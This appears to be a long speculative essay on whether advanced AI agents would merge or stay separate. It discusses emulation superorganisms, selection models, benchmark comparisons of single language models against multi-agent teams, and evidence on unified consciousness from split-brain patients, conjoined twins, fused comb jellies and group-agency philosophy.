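Agents could also get the benefits of a common goal by having one from the start. Shulman's paper is mainly about whole brain emulations, software models that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. Owners could copy an emulation as easily as any other program. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

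A superorganism of emulations could save one member when it was most rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. Its members would consent to this treatment, whereas a self-interested emulation would try to escape. Shulman expects these practices to raise productivity so much that superorganisms might take over an unregulated market.

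The group's members stay loyal because they all start from the same saved state. Before making many copies, the group can run that state in staged situations to test its loyalty, and can inspect the software directly. Copies that run for a long time might come to want different things, so the group replaces them with fresh ones before that happens. The members remain separate programs that send each other messages, but they have little reason to bargain or cheat.

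However, copies of an agent don't always share a goal. If an agent wants to survive, each copy will want its own survival, so a hundred copies will have a hundred different goals. Shulman has a partial answer. An emulation that is about to split into two successors and cares equally about both will want them to care equally about each other, and can train itself accordingly before the split.

Robin Hanson, the economist who expected robots to keep the peace through property law, was unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that organisms and human groups share values much more closely on small scales, such as within one brain or team, than on large ones. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of effort.

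Resetting every worker to the same saved state also discards what they have learned. Suppose one copy trains as an engineer and scores 10 at engineering and 4 at law, while another trains as a lawyer and scores the reverse. If nobody can combine the two minds, a group that allows only one template may have to use a generalist who scores 7 at both. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains more efficiently. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life before its owners created it.

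Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that shared values alone would produce a world government. It is weaker against the idea that they would produce moderately large groups, and he accepts that workers trained from the same template would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. Either way, copies that already want the same thing gain little by merging their goals. They might still want to combine their skills, but Hanson expects that to be difficult.

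### Competition, niches and the "internalization gap"

Agents may not be free to weigh all this at leisure, because competition could eliminate those that organise themselves less effectively. A recent and openly speculative line of argument about artificial minds uses a simple model of selection to ask whether separate individuals would last. Let *S*(π) be how well an agent with policy π does in competition, and let β be the strength of selection. The share of agents that end up with policy π is

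p(π) = e^(βS(π)) / Z

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. If there are only two policies, with scores of 10 and 9, the better one ends up with 73% of the population when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the worse policy disappears.

In this model, agents keep only the differences that competition doesn't eliminate. Two policies might be equally good, or differ in something irrelevant, like the names a programmer gives to variables. Competition might also be weak enough to allow somewhat worse policies. If an agent at a distance *x* from the best policy loses ½λ*x*², and agents can lose up to ε and still compete, they can differ from the best policy by up to √(2ε/λ). A trait that matters a hundred times less can therefore vary ten times as widely.

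Yet living things have competed intensely for billions of years, and no single organism has replaced all the others. One reason is that an organism's success depends on which others are around. A predator that becomes very common runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it, so its success creates a niche for its rivals. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Stronger selection can then preserve a mixture of types, because any type that becomes too common loses its advantage faster.

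High intelligence might change this if it let an agent copy any strategy its rivals used, an assumption known as strategy stealing. The most intelligent agent would then do best, whatever the others did. It could fill every niche with its own specialists, as a body has nerve, liver and blood cells. These specialists could be extremely varied, but they would not own resources, choose their goals or control how they changed, and one that began to pursue its own ends would be like a cancer.

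Strategy stealing is a demanding assumption. Extra intelligence takes resources, and at some point the gain may not justify them. Some strategies also depend on who uses them. A clever person could issue the same orders as a president, but nobody would obey. An agent that is better in general may not be better at every specialised task. If many agents of similar strength exist at the start, they could also band together against whichever one was pulling ahead.

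Whether agents stay separate therefore depends largely on the "internalization gap", which is what independent minds can achieve that one large mind could not reproduce by absorbing them or running similar minds inside itself. Separate agents tend to disappear if the gap is zero and selection is strong, because independence then brings no advantage, but if the gap is large, competition itself keeps them apart.

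The model shows which factors matter, but it can't determine how large the gap is. It also doesn't show that a singleton would be efficient. Selection requires competitors, and a singleton without any could stay wasteful for as long as its resources lasted.

### One AI or a team, for the same computing budget

Experiments with teams of language models offer some evidence about the gap. The models all work on the task they are given and have no private interests, so the results mostly reflect the advantages and disadvantages of dividing up the thinking.

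*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one model with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. The single model and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens used to reason before answering. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers passed their results along, and another agent wrote the answer. In the debating team, two agents answered the question and criticised each other. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

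| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, neither the single model nor the teams could reason usefully. With 1,000, the single model scored 3 to 4 points higher than these teams, and with 10,000 the debating team scored almost as high as the single model. The single model also tended to use fewer of the tokens it was allowed.

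Tran and Kiela explain its advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but can't add any. This guarantees an advantage only for a model that makes perfect use of what it has. When the researchers replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single model stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70%, the team did clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped it to filter out the noise.

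Many earlier studies had favoured teams partly because they gave the teams more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single quick answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. In one of the studies, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time, five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five answers without discussion was right 74.7% of the time.

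Communication can add information only if the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the example of three agents who each know the result of one coin toss and want to know whether the total number of heads is odd. If two of them pool their results, they still know nothing about the answer, but all three together know it for certain. Even when agents have different evidence, communication may not help. In a test that split the evidence between agents, the debating team did worse than random guessing among the four options, so its members had evidently failed to combine what they knew.

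Whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same total number of working steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, because the team's members could investigate different sources in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. The teams used much of their budget discussing steps that one agent could simply take.

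*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the general choice as one between making a single agent stronger and running more agents in parallel. A small calculation shows what it turns on. Suppose an agent with computing budget *x* makes an estimate whose variance, a measure of its typical error, is proportional to x^(−β). Here β measures how quickly extra computing improves one agent. If *N* agents share the budget equally, make independent errors and average their answers, the variance changes by a factor of

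N^(β − 1)

Splitting the budget among four agents halves the variance if β = 0.5 but quadruples it if β = 2. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so splitting is less useful than the formula implies.

Even the finance result doesn't show that independent agents would do better than a merged one, because its teams worked in parallel and a merged agent could organise the same work inside itself. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a lead agent sends out workers and combines their reports. The teams did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much, so the budgets were not equal. Workers were most useful for exploring how an unfamiliar program behaved before the lead wrote any code. Using them only at that stage worked as well as using them throughout, at half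 the cost.

Several lines of thought sometimes outperform one, but the experiments don't show whether several owners with different goals would outperform a single owner. An internalization gap would have to come from something a single owner could not or would not organise.

### Independent exploration and distance

Exploration is the most plausible reason for agents to stay separate. A merged agent can send out a thousand searchers, but it decides which directions are promising, and the searchers may all share its blind spots. Ines and Tomas might try different crops because they disagree about what a good harvest is, and one of them might find something that no joint plan would have included. A merged agent could imitate this by letting some of its parts work semi-independently for a long time and then reabsorbing them, but it would have to let them continue projects that looked like mistakes.

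Distance gives agents a more secure independence, because no message can travel faster than light. One person who expects individuality to last compares an expanding AI to today's trading firms, which pay to put their computers close to stock exchanges. An AI spread across space would likewise need decision-makers close to events. They would see different things, learn to handle different conditions, and often have to act before they could consult anyone.

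Distance is a good reason to expect many local minds, but they could all serve the same goal, which Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows. The argument's supporter replies that identical twins with the same values are still two people. That is a fair point about individuality, but Dai's argument is about agents with conflicting goals, and distance alone doesn't create those. Conflict would arise if the local minds' goals diverged and the centre couldn't correct them in time, though the distant minds might welcome the freedom.

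Distance alone would do little to keep agents separate within the solar system. Light takes hours to reach the outer planets and up to about a year to reach the edge of the Oort cloud, the shell of icy bodies around the Sun, but empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months. Permanent separation requires far greater distances. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some regions so far apart that nothing in one can ever affect the other. Even then, agents that began with the same goal and kept it would want the same things.

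### Could a merged agent stay unified?

*God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy's essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that no agent could stay unified for long. The concepts behind its values would become outdated as it changed the world, much as Americans no longer agree on what liberty requires. Its specialised parts would develop their own interests, as armies, cities and intelligence agencies do within a state. Without an outside enemy to force them to cooperate, these parts would compete for control. The essay also says that mathematicians have failed to design an agent that provably keeps its values, and suggests that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this impossible.

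The comparison with states is the most persuasive part, and it fits Hanson's point that parts that adapt to local conditions may change their values. But states are made up of people who had their own goals before they joined, while the parts of a newly built AI may have none. A person alone on an island has no enemies either, and their mind doesn't usually split into opposing factions. Whether an AI's parts would develop separate interests probably depends on how it was built and how independently they had to learn.

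The mathematical argument is weaker. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, and they regularly do so for programs they have designed with proof in mind. Löb's theorem, which Palladium's essay lists among the obstacles, is what lets the two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate. A research programme's failure to find a stable design is evidence that the problem is hard, but doesn't prove that it has no solution.

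If a merged agent has to keep watching its parts and settling disputes between them, Dai was too optimistic in supposing it would have nobody to supervise. Such an agent might resemble Ngo's coalition of bargaining goals more than a single maximiser.

### When merging wins and when it loses

These obstacles can all enter the comparison between a merger and a contract. Let *M* be what the agents spend once to negotiate, build and check a merged agent. Let *t* be what they lose each season by trading as separate parties, and *r* what the merged agent loses each season through its own problems. If *t* is greater than *r*, the merger breaks even after

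M / (t − r) seasons

The farmers' merger broke even after 20 seasons, with *M* at 10, *t* at 0.5 and *r* at zero. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the merged agent has the wrong goal and produces none of their combined income of 6, an expected loss of 0.12 a season. If it also loses 0.1 a season to keeping its parts in line and 0.1 to missing ideas that independent farmers would have had, *r* is 0.32 and the merger takes about 56 seasons to break even. If better contracts reduced *t* to 0.3, the merger would never break even.

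Merging is therefore most likely between agents that expect to deal with each other for a very long time, are close enough to act on one plan, and can state their goals precisely enough to build and check a successor together. They must also face a problem that contracts handle badly, such as important facts that neither can ever verify from outside. A large and obvious gain for both would help, because they could then agree on terms without knowing each other's exact position.

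Agents do better to stay separate if they can read each other's code and bind themselves to conditional promises, since they can then cooperate with little effort while keeping their own goals. Copies that already want the same thing have no conflict for a merger to remove. Agents unsure of their goals, or unable to inspect what they are building, risk giving everything to a successor that serves neither of them if they merge. If independent minds keep finding things that a single planner would miss, even agents that could merge safely would do better to stay apart and trade what they find.

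## What happens to consciousness when brains are divided or joined?

Two agents could work out that merging would benefit them and still not know whether it would leave them with one consciousness. Nobody has joined two adult minds. The closest evidence comes from patients whose brains were surgically divided, a pair of twins born with connected brains, and small sea animals that fuse after an injury.

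### Testing one half of a brain at a time

Some people have epilepsy that drugs can't control. Since the 1940s, surgeons have treated a few of them by cutting the corpus callosum, the bridge of fibres between the two hemispheres, so that seizures are less likely to spread. In Los Angeles in the 1960s, Phillip Vogel and Joseph Bogen also cut some smaller bridges in their early patients (Corballis, 2010, *Visions of the Split Brain*). Later surgeons usually left those intact. Connections deeper in the brain survive either operation.

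These "split-brain" patients mostly behave normally after the surgery and report feeling unchanged. The effects appear when an experimenter gets information to only one hemisphere, which is possible because many nerve pathways cross to the opposite side of the brain. The right hemisphere receives visual information from the left of the point a person is looking at and controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives information from the right of that point and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

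Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this wiring in experiments in the 1960s. When they showed a patient a picture on the right, he could name it. When they showed it on the left, he said he had seen nothing, yet his left hand could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes two tests of a patient called Joe. In one, he saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. In the other, experimenters flashed a digit on the left, Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. That looks like two agents playing a game, although Joe may simply have known the digit and had trouble saying it.

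*Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* compares split-brain tests to sending messages to someone out of sight. If each reply reflects only the latest message, different agents are probably answering. If the replies combine messages, there may be one agent, or several who pass the messages around. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) report in *Unifying control over the body* that when experimenters showed "hot" to a patient's right hemisphere and "dog" to his left, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

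### Divided perception, undivided consciousness?

The classic studies mostly described what patients did, without measuring how much the choice of hand or voice mattered. *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in two patients, DDC and DDV, after scans had confirmed that the cut was complete. *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (Jarrett, 2017) describes five experiments over several years. The patients located or identified shapes and pictures on either side of a screen, or compared one side with the other. They answered with the left hand, right hand or voice.

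On the classic account, the patients should respond correctly with the left hand only to things on the left, and with the right hand or voice only to things on the right. Instead, they noticed things anywhere in view and recognised their location, orientation and identity well above chance, whichever way they answered. This was also true of answers they were confident about, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious seeing. Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that the patients had also told the researchers they saw the whole visual field, controlled their whole body and noticed no second agent.

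Split-brain patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) argues that one agent sees everything but can't integrate the two streams of sight.

One result is especially hard for the classic account to explain. A patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. Each hemisphere seemed to have its own strengths, yet it made no difference which hand he used or whether he spoke. If each hemisphere were a separate agent controlling its own hand, he should have done badly when he used his right hand to respond to pictures on the left.

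Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues think two streams of consciousness could produce the same results by cooperating. Connections deep in the brain might carry rough information, such as where something is. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side, perhaps enough for pointing. And the hemispheres might cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which the patients had many years to practise.

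An earlier patient, LB, shows how cueing can work. He could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer over the larger ones. He admitted he counted silently until one number "stood out". Pinto's group replied that their patients did not respond significantly more slowly by hand when the information had to cross between hemispheres. Volz and colleagues answered that the group had not reported timings for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most telling.

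Split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides of the visual field, as two people would if each searched half. Healthy people gained nothing from this arrangement. The result shows that the hemispheres can search separately, but it doesn't show that a patient has two consciousnesses, because much visual processing is unconscious and these searches could be too.

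Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, argue that the dispute conflates two questions: whether a single agent controls both hands (rational unity, in this report's terms) and whether the patient's experiences belong together (phenomenal unity). Even if DDC is one agent, his experience is hard to describe as fully unified when he can't compare two shapes in front of him. Schechter and Bayne are uncertain whether he is unified in either sense, and suggest that his consciousness may be partly unified.

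In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed a patient one stimulus and then a second that told him what to do with the first. Information did cross between the hemispheres. They propose that it can cross by a second, more symbolic route when a patient has to think deliberately. A single agent might be using a slow route, or two agents might be exchanging something like messages. In the 2020 review, Pinto, Volz, Schechter, Bayne and eight others had agreed that the evidence was insufficient to decide between one consciousness and two.

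### How much of the bridge does unity need?

A surgeon in Germany set out to cut a young man's whole corpus callosum but left about a centimetre intact at the back because a nearby artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). This rear section, the splenium, normally carries visual information, so researchers expected the patient, BT, to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands.

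Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients whose cut was complete. In some trials, one hemisphere could both receive the information and respond. All the patients did well when a touch and the response to it involved the same hand, for example. In other trials the information had to cross, with these results:

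| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the matching place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT was almost certainly not guessing. With five possible numbers of fingers, the chance of guessing correctly four times in a row is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. TJ attempted only one object because she insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, although that hand could accurately show where the experimenter had touched it.

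Brain scans were consistent with the tests. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that patients with some rear fibres intact, even only a centimetre, still had widespread coordination between the hemispheres. Complete cuts severely disrupted it. PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* reports that the study included four patients with complete cuts, two with partial cuts and 100 healthy adults for comparison.

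The whole bridge is roughly ten centimetres long, so if its fibres were evenly spread, the centimetre BT kept would contain about 25 million of them. That fits Sotala and Valpola's guess at the number needed to join two minds. BT's results also suggest that the fibres need not connect every region to its counterpart, because his touch information crossed through a part of the bridge that normally serves vision.

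Time to adapt may matter as much as the number of fibres. BT had almost six years before his first tests, whereas the other three had between six months and just under three years. Earlier researchers tested patients with only a splenium within six months of surgery and found that some kinds of information still failed to cross between the hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may also be a minimum number of fibres below which the brain can't reorganise itself. Yet people born without a corpus callosum often show no such deficits, probably because their brains grow other routes from the start, so no single number of fibres is likely to be necessary for every brain.

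The three patients with complete cuts are some evidence against Pinto's interpretation, because they showed clear deficits even though their deep connections were intact. Models presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) likewise suggest that deep connections alone can't support widespread coordination. But the finger-counting test required spoken answers, so it could not show whether the left hand would have done better. There were also few trials. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, when guessing would give him one on average. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is 0.058, which is above the 0.05 cutoff, so the researchers classed his result as guessing.

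The psychologist Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that the findings could be "direct evidence" that unified consciousness needs only the critical rear section. But the tests show only that information from one side can guide a response on the other. This is access unity, which a zombie could also have. BT's two hemispheres probably support one consciousness, since he behaves in every tested respect like people whom everyone takes to have one. That evidence is indirect, because no task measured his experience itself.

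### Twins with a link between their brains

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from every sense except smell. The twins grew up with a connection that other people lack, unlike split-brain patients, who lost one through surgery.

Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, collects reports about the twins Krista and Tatiana from documentaries, newspapers and the family. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell where someone is touching the other. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana from eating it, apparently because she can taste it too. Each twin can move some of the other's limbs. Their mother has never seen one of them happy without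 the other. The girls say they talk to each other in their heads.

Krista and Tatiana still seem to be two subjects. They have different personalities and sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Each can move some limbs that the other apparently can't, so each probably has her own sense of being in control. When Tatiana fell on a sledge, Krista said she felt it but it didn't hurt her, although both girls cried.

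As of 2020, no scientific team had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins. The documentary-makers chose striking scenes for television, and nobody had systematically checked how often the girls were right. Cochrane proposes an easy test in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud together. If they chose randomly, they would match about once in a thousand tries, and it would be difficult to signal such a large number with small movements. Success would show that they can exchange thoughts, but their experiences could still be separate, like those of two people talking on the telephone.

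Suppose someone pinches Krista's arm and both girls feel it. There might be one pain that belongs to both, or two very similar pains. Cochrane argues for one pain, at least in part, and the argument runs as follows:

- Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where all experience comes together.
- Each aspect of an experience therefore probably occurs where the brain processes that aspect, without a later copy elsewhere.
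- Some of the processing of pain takes place in the thalamus or before it.
- For Tatiana to feel Krista's arm, she must draw on processing that has already happened in Krista's brain.
- So when both are conscious of the pain, some of what they feel is one and the same experience.

Cochrane compares this to a musical note. If both twins heard the same D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural, the chords would sound different but the D could be shared. Similarly, the twins might share a pain but differ in how much they attend to it or mind it.

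Hirstein, who proposed a surgical way to share an experience, thinks the twins may not share one. The signals may split before they give rise to any experience and then travel through two separate brains. Each girl would then have her own pain, and the two pains would be similar because they had the same source, just as one television signal can produce separate pictures in two houses.

Several theories of consciousness favour this reading, because they require processing at later stages than the thalamus. Cochrane answers that the process that makes a pain conscious may happen somewhere other than where the pain's content is located. Tatiana's and Krista's brains could each perform that process on the same content in Krista's thalamus. Copying the content would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what is already there. Damage to one site in the brain can also remove a specific aspect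 of experience, which suggests that this aspect has no copy elsewhere.

This makes sharing a serious possibility, but "probably" seems too strong. Tatiana's brain certainly depends on what Krista's thalamus does, but the thalamus could supply information without containing any of the experience. Damage to an early stage of processing would remove the same aspect of experience even if that stage only supplied information to a later one. Cochrane accepts that early damage can have such effects, so the argument depends heavily on whether thalamic activity contains any of the felt quality of pain, which neuroscientists have not settled.

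Brain scans might still provide some evidence. Sharing would look more likely if both girls reported seeing movement while only one brain's motion area was active, and separate experiences would look more likely if activity in the two brains was clearly out of step. For a decisive test, researchers would have to change how the pain felt to one girl and check whether it had to change for the other as well, but nobody can alter brain activity that precisely, and it would be wrong to try it on the twins.

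What the twins share may also depend on the sense involved. Pain seems to reach both girls automatically, while seeing through the other's eyes apparently takes a deliberate effort to "tune in". If so, a twin can decline to share sight, somewhat as she could decline a telephone call, while pain spreads more like a calcium spike through a gap junction.

### Comb jellies that fuse

Comb jellies are soft, transparent sea animals with a simple network of nerves. Researchers at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, noticed an unusually large one with two rear ends, which had been two injured animals the day before. In *Rapid physiological integration of fused ctenophores*, Jokura, Anttonen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fusion by cutting pieces from pairs of animals and keeping the wounded sides together. Nine of ten pairs fused, according to Cell Press'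 *After injury, these comb jellies can fuse to become one*.

When the researchers poked one side of a fused pair, muscles on both sides contracted. The two halves still made some independent movements for the first hour, but within two hours, Sankaran (2024) reports, 95% of their muscle contractions were synchronised. Jokura and colleagues infer that electrical signals were passing from one nervous system to the other. The digestive tracts also joined, so food that one half swallowed could reach the other. The researchers think the animals may lack a system for telling their own tissue from another's, which in many species would lead the body to reject the join.

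The comb jellies coordinated far faster than Sotala and Valpola expected two linked human brains would, perhaps because a signal that means "contract" needs little translation. But the animals did not merge completely. Each kept its own apical organ, a sensory structure that helps control movement. *Fused comb jellies share their secrets of regeneration*, in Advanced Science News, reports that the researchers want to know which of the two organs drives the body at a given time. The answer would help show whether the pair has one controller or two that take turns.

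None of this is evidence of joint consciousness. The experiment measured movement and digestion, and nobody knows whether a single comb jelly has any experience that could be unified with another's.

### People whose brain activity rises and falls together

Recordings from two people's brains at once show that activity in some areas tends to rise and fall together when the people talk, play music together or watch the same film. Two brains can synchronise without any connection between them, so synchrony does not by itself show that two minds have become one, although popular accounts sometimes describe it that way.

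Suppose Ines and Tomas watch the same film in separate houses. Half of the variation in each one's brain signal comes from the film and half from their own unrelated thoughts. The correlation between their signals is then

film / (film + own thoughts) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

That correlation is strong, even though neither farmer has affected the other. If they were talking to each other, some of the synchrony would come from their mutual influence, but that influence would still travel through sound and sight. Two drummers can keep perfect time while each hears the music in a separate consciousness.

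The same problem arises within one person's brain. After complete split-brain surgery, some areas of the two hemispheres still seem coordinated in scans. To test whether shared input could explain this, a team at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society scanned eight split-brain patients at rest and during 15 minutes of a film. If shared sights and sounds can make two disconnected hemispheres look connected, they can do the same for the brains of two people in a cinema.

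### How strong is each case?

| Case | Evidence about joint behaviour | Evidence about joint experience |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cut | Strong that some information can't cross; disputed whether one agent remains | Weak in either direction |
| One centimetre of the bridge left | Strong, but mainly from one patient | Moderate, by comparison with ordinary people |
| Hogan twins | Moderate, from films and family reports | Suggestive, if Cochrane is right about where pain occurs |
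| Fused comb jellies | Strong for movement, incomplete for the rest of the body | None |
| Synchronised brains | Weak without a control for shared input | None |

Split-brain research has the best chance of improving its grade soon, although the operation is now rare and few patients remain. De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to answer by imagining something different for each. A scanner would then read the choice from each hemisphere separately, so neither hand nor voice could blur the result. Two independent hemispheres choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, and the chance of ten agreements in a row would be

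(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

Frequent disagreement between the hemispheres would be good evidence of two agents. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres with the same memories might prefer the same option, and connections deep in the brain might let one follow the other. Even a clear result would be evidence only about who makes the decisions, because a patient could in principle have two decision-makers within one field of consciousness.

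## Does acting as one agent make one consciousness?

A brain with two decision-makers in one field of consciousness is so far only a theoretical possibility. The opposite arrangement is common in companies, courts and states, which make decisions as units although each member has a separate consciousness. If such groups have experiences of their own, agents that merge their goals might become conscious as a group without trying to. If such groups don't, becoming one conscious mind takes more than a shared goal.

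### How a court can hold a view its judges reject

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if its members organise themselves in the right way. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises the book's claims that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and goals to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations.

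Suppose Tomas sues Ines for breaking their water contract. He should win only if the contract was valid and she broke it. Three judges hear the case.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did Ines break it? | Should Tomas win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court adopted all three majority views, it would contradict itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from the answers. Tomas then wins, although two of the three judges think he should lose.

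List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of views if it treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A court that keeps its rulings consistent will therefore sometimes have to hold a view that most of its judges reject. A lawyer trying to predict the court's next decision may learn more from its past reasoning than from asking each judge who should win. Similarly, a company can keep pursuing a goal after everyone who chose that goal has left.

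Few philosophers conclude that the court feels anything. When it rules for Tomas, one judge may be pleased and two annoyed, but votes, rules and written records seem to explain the ruling completely, without the court itself feeling anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that companies, courts and states can be agents, but tentatively argues that they lack phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, a company can be responsible for what it does, but only people suffer when it goes bankrupt.

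However, explaining the ruling without mentioning feelings is weak evidence that there are none. A neuroscientist might also explain everything Ines does by describing her neurons, but Ines would still feel the cold water.

### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2015) develops this point into an argument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. A materialist will probably agree that rabbits are conscious, because their bodies and nervous systems are so much like ours. She should also accept that aliens who behaved very much like people would be conscious, even if they were physically very different from us, because denying it would be prejudice in favour of Earth.

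Schwitzgebel imagines one of these aliens with millions of tiny insects in its head instead of neurons. The insects' interactions produce intelligent behaviour. If such a creature can be conscious, it is hard to see why the parts of a conscious being have to touch. A group spread over a large area could then be conscious too, and the rabbit example shows that the group wouldn't have to be very clever.

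If materialism is true, the United States seems to qualify as conscious. It is a physical thing with people among its parts, and it processes a great deal of information and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, adds that it reports on and criticises itself in language, which suggests that it can monitor its own condition. He doesn't insist that the country is conscious. A reader could accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a good reason to accept materialism without the conclusion, or become more sceptical of this kind of metaphysics.

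Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes that a group can't be conscious if it contains conscious parts, such as people, who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that this rule may not exclude all existing groups, that it seems ad hoc, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. For example, whether the insect-headed alien felt pain could depend on what happened inside each insect, even if the alien behaved the same either way.

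These are good objections to Kammerer's rule, but the original argument has a weak step too. The case for consciousness in rabbits relies on biology like ours, and the case for consciousness in aliens relies on behaviour like ours. The United States has neither to the same degree. It has goals and describes itself, but it does not act much like a single person or a rabbit. A materialist could reasonably be less sure that it is conscious than that rabbits or aliens are.

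Other philosophers take positions in between. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that groups could in principle integrate information well enough to be conscious, but that their experience would probably be very different from their members' experience. Pettit endorses some form of group consciousness. According to *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), he hopes for a mild form that is not too "challenging and mysterious", though it is unclear exactly what he is committed to.

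Danaher and Petersen suggest that if Schwitzgebel is right, nearly everyone already belongs to a hivemind with phenomenological unity. This doesn't follow in the strict sense of phenomenal unity. The country would have its own stream of experience, separate from its citizens' streams, which would also remain separate from one another. A woman in Ohio with toothache would not share the pain with her neighbours, and the country need not feel it either. So even if a company of two farmers had experiences, it might never experience Ines's cold hands and Tomas's blossom together.

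### One broadcast or two?

General arguments about groups don't establish how closely two minds must be connected to become one. Theories of consciousness give more definite answers, although their advocates developed them mainly for single brains.

Global neuronal workspace theory explains consciousness by how information spreads in the brain. Many specialised processes run at once outside a person's awareness. Information becomes conscious when a network of regions, especially in the prefrontal cortex, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, call this amplification "ignition". When Ines becomes conscious of a heron, for example, she can remember it, talk about it and decide to walk towards it.

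The theory seems to imply that the number of minds in two linked brains depends on the number of broadcasting networks. If Tomas describes the heron by telephone, his words compete for Ines's attention like any other sound, and each farmer has a separate broadcast. A bundle of fibres from his auditory cortex to her visual cortex would change which interpretation wins in her brain, but there would still be two broadcasts. Even if the link copied every winning item from his brain into hers, there might still be two networks broadcasting the same thing.

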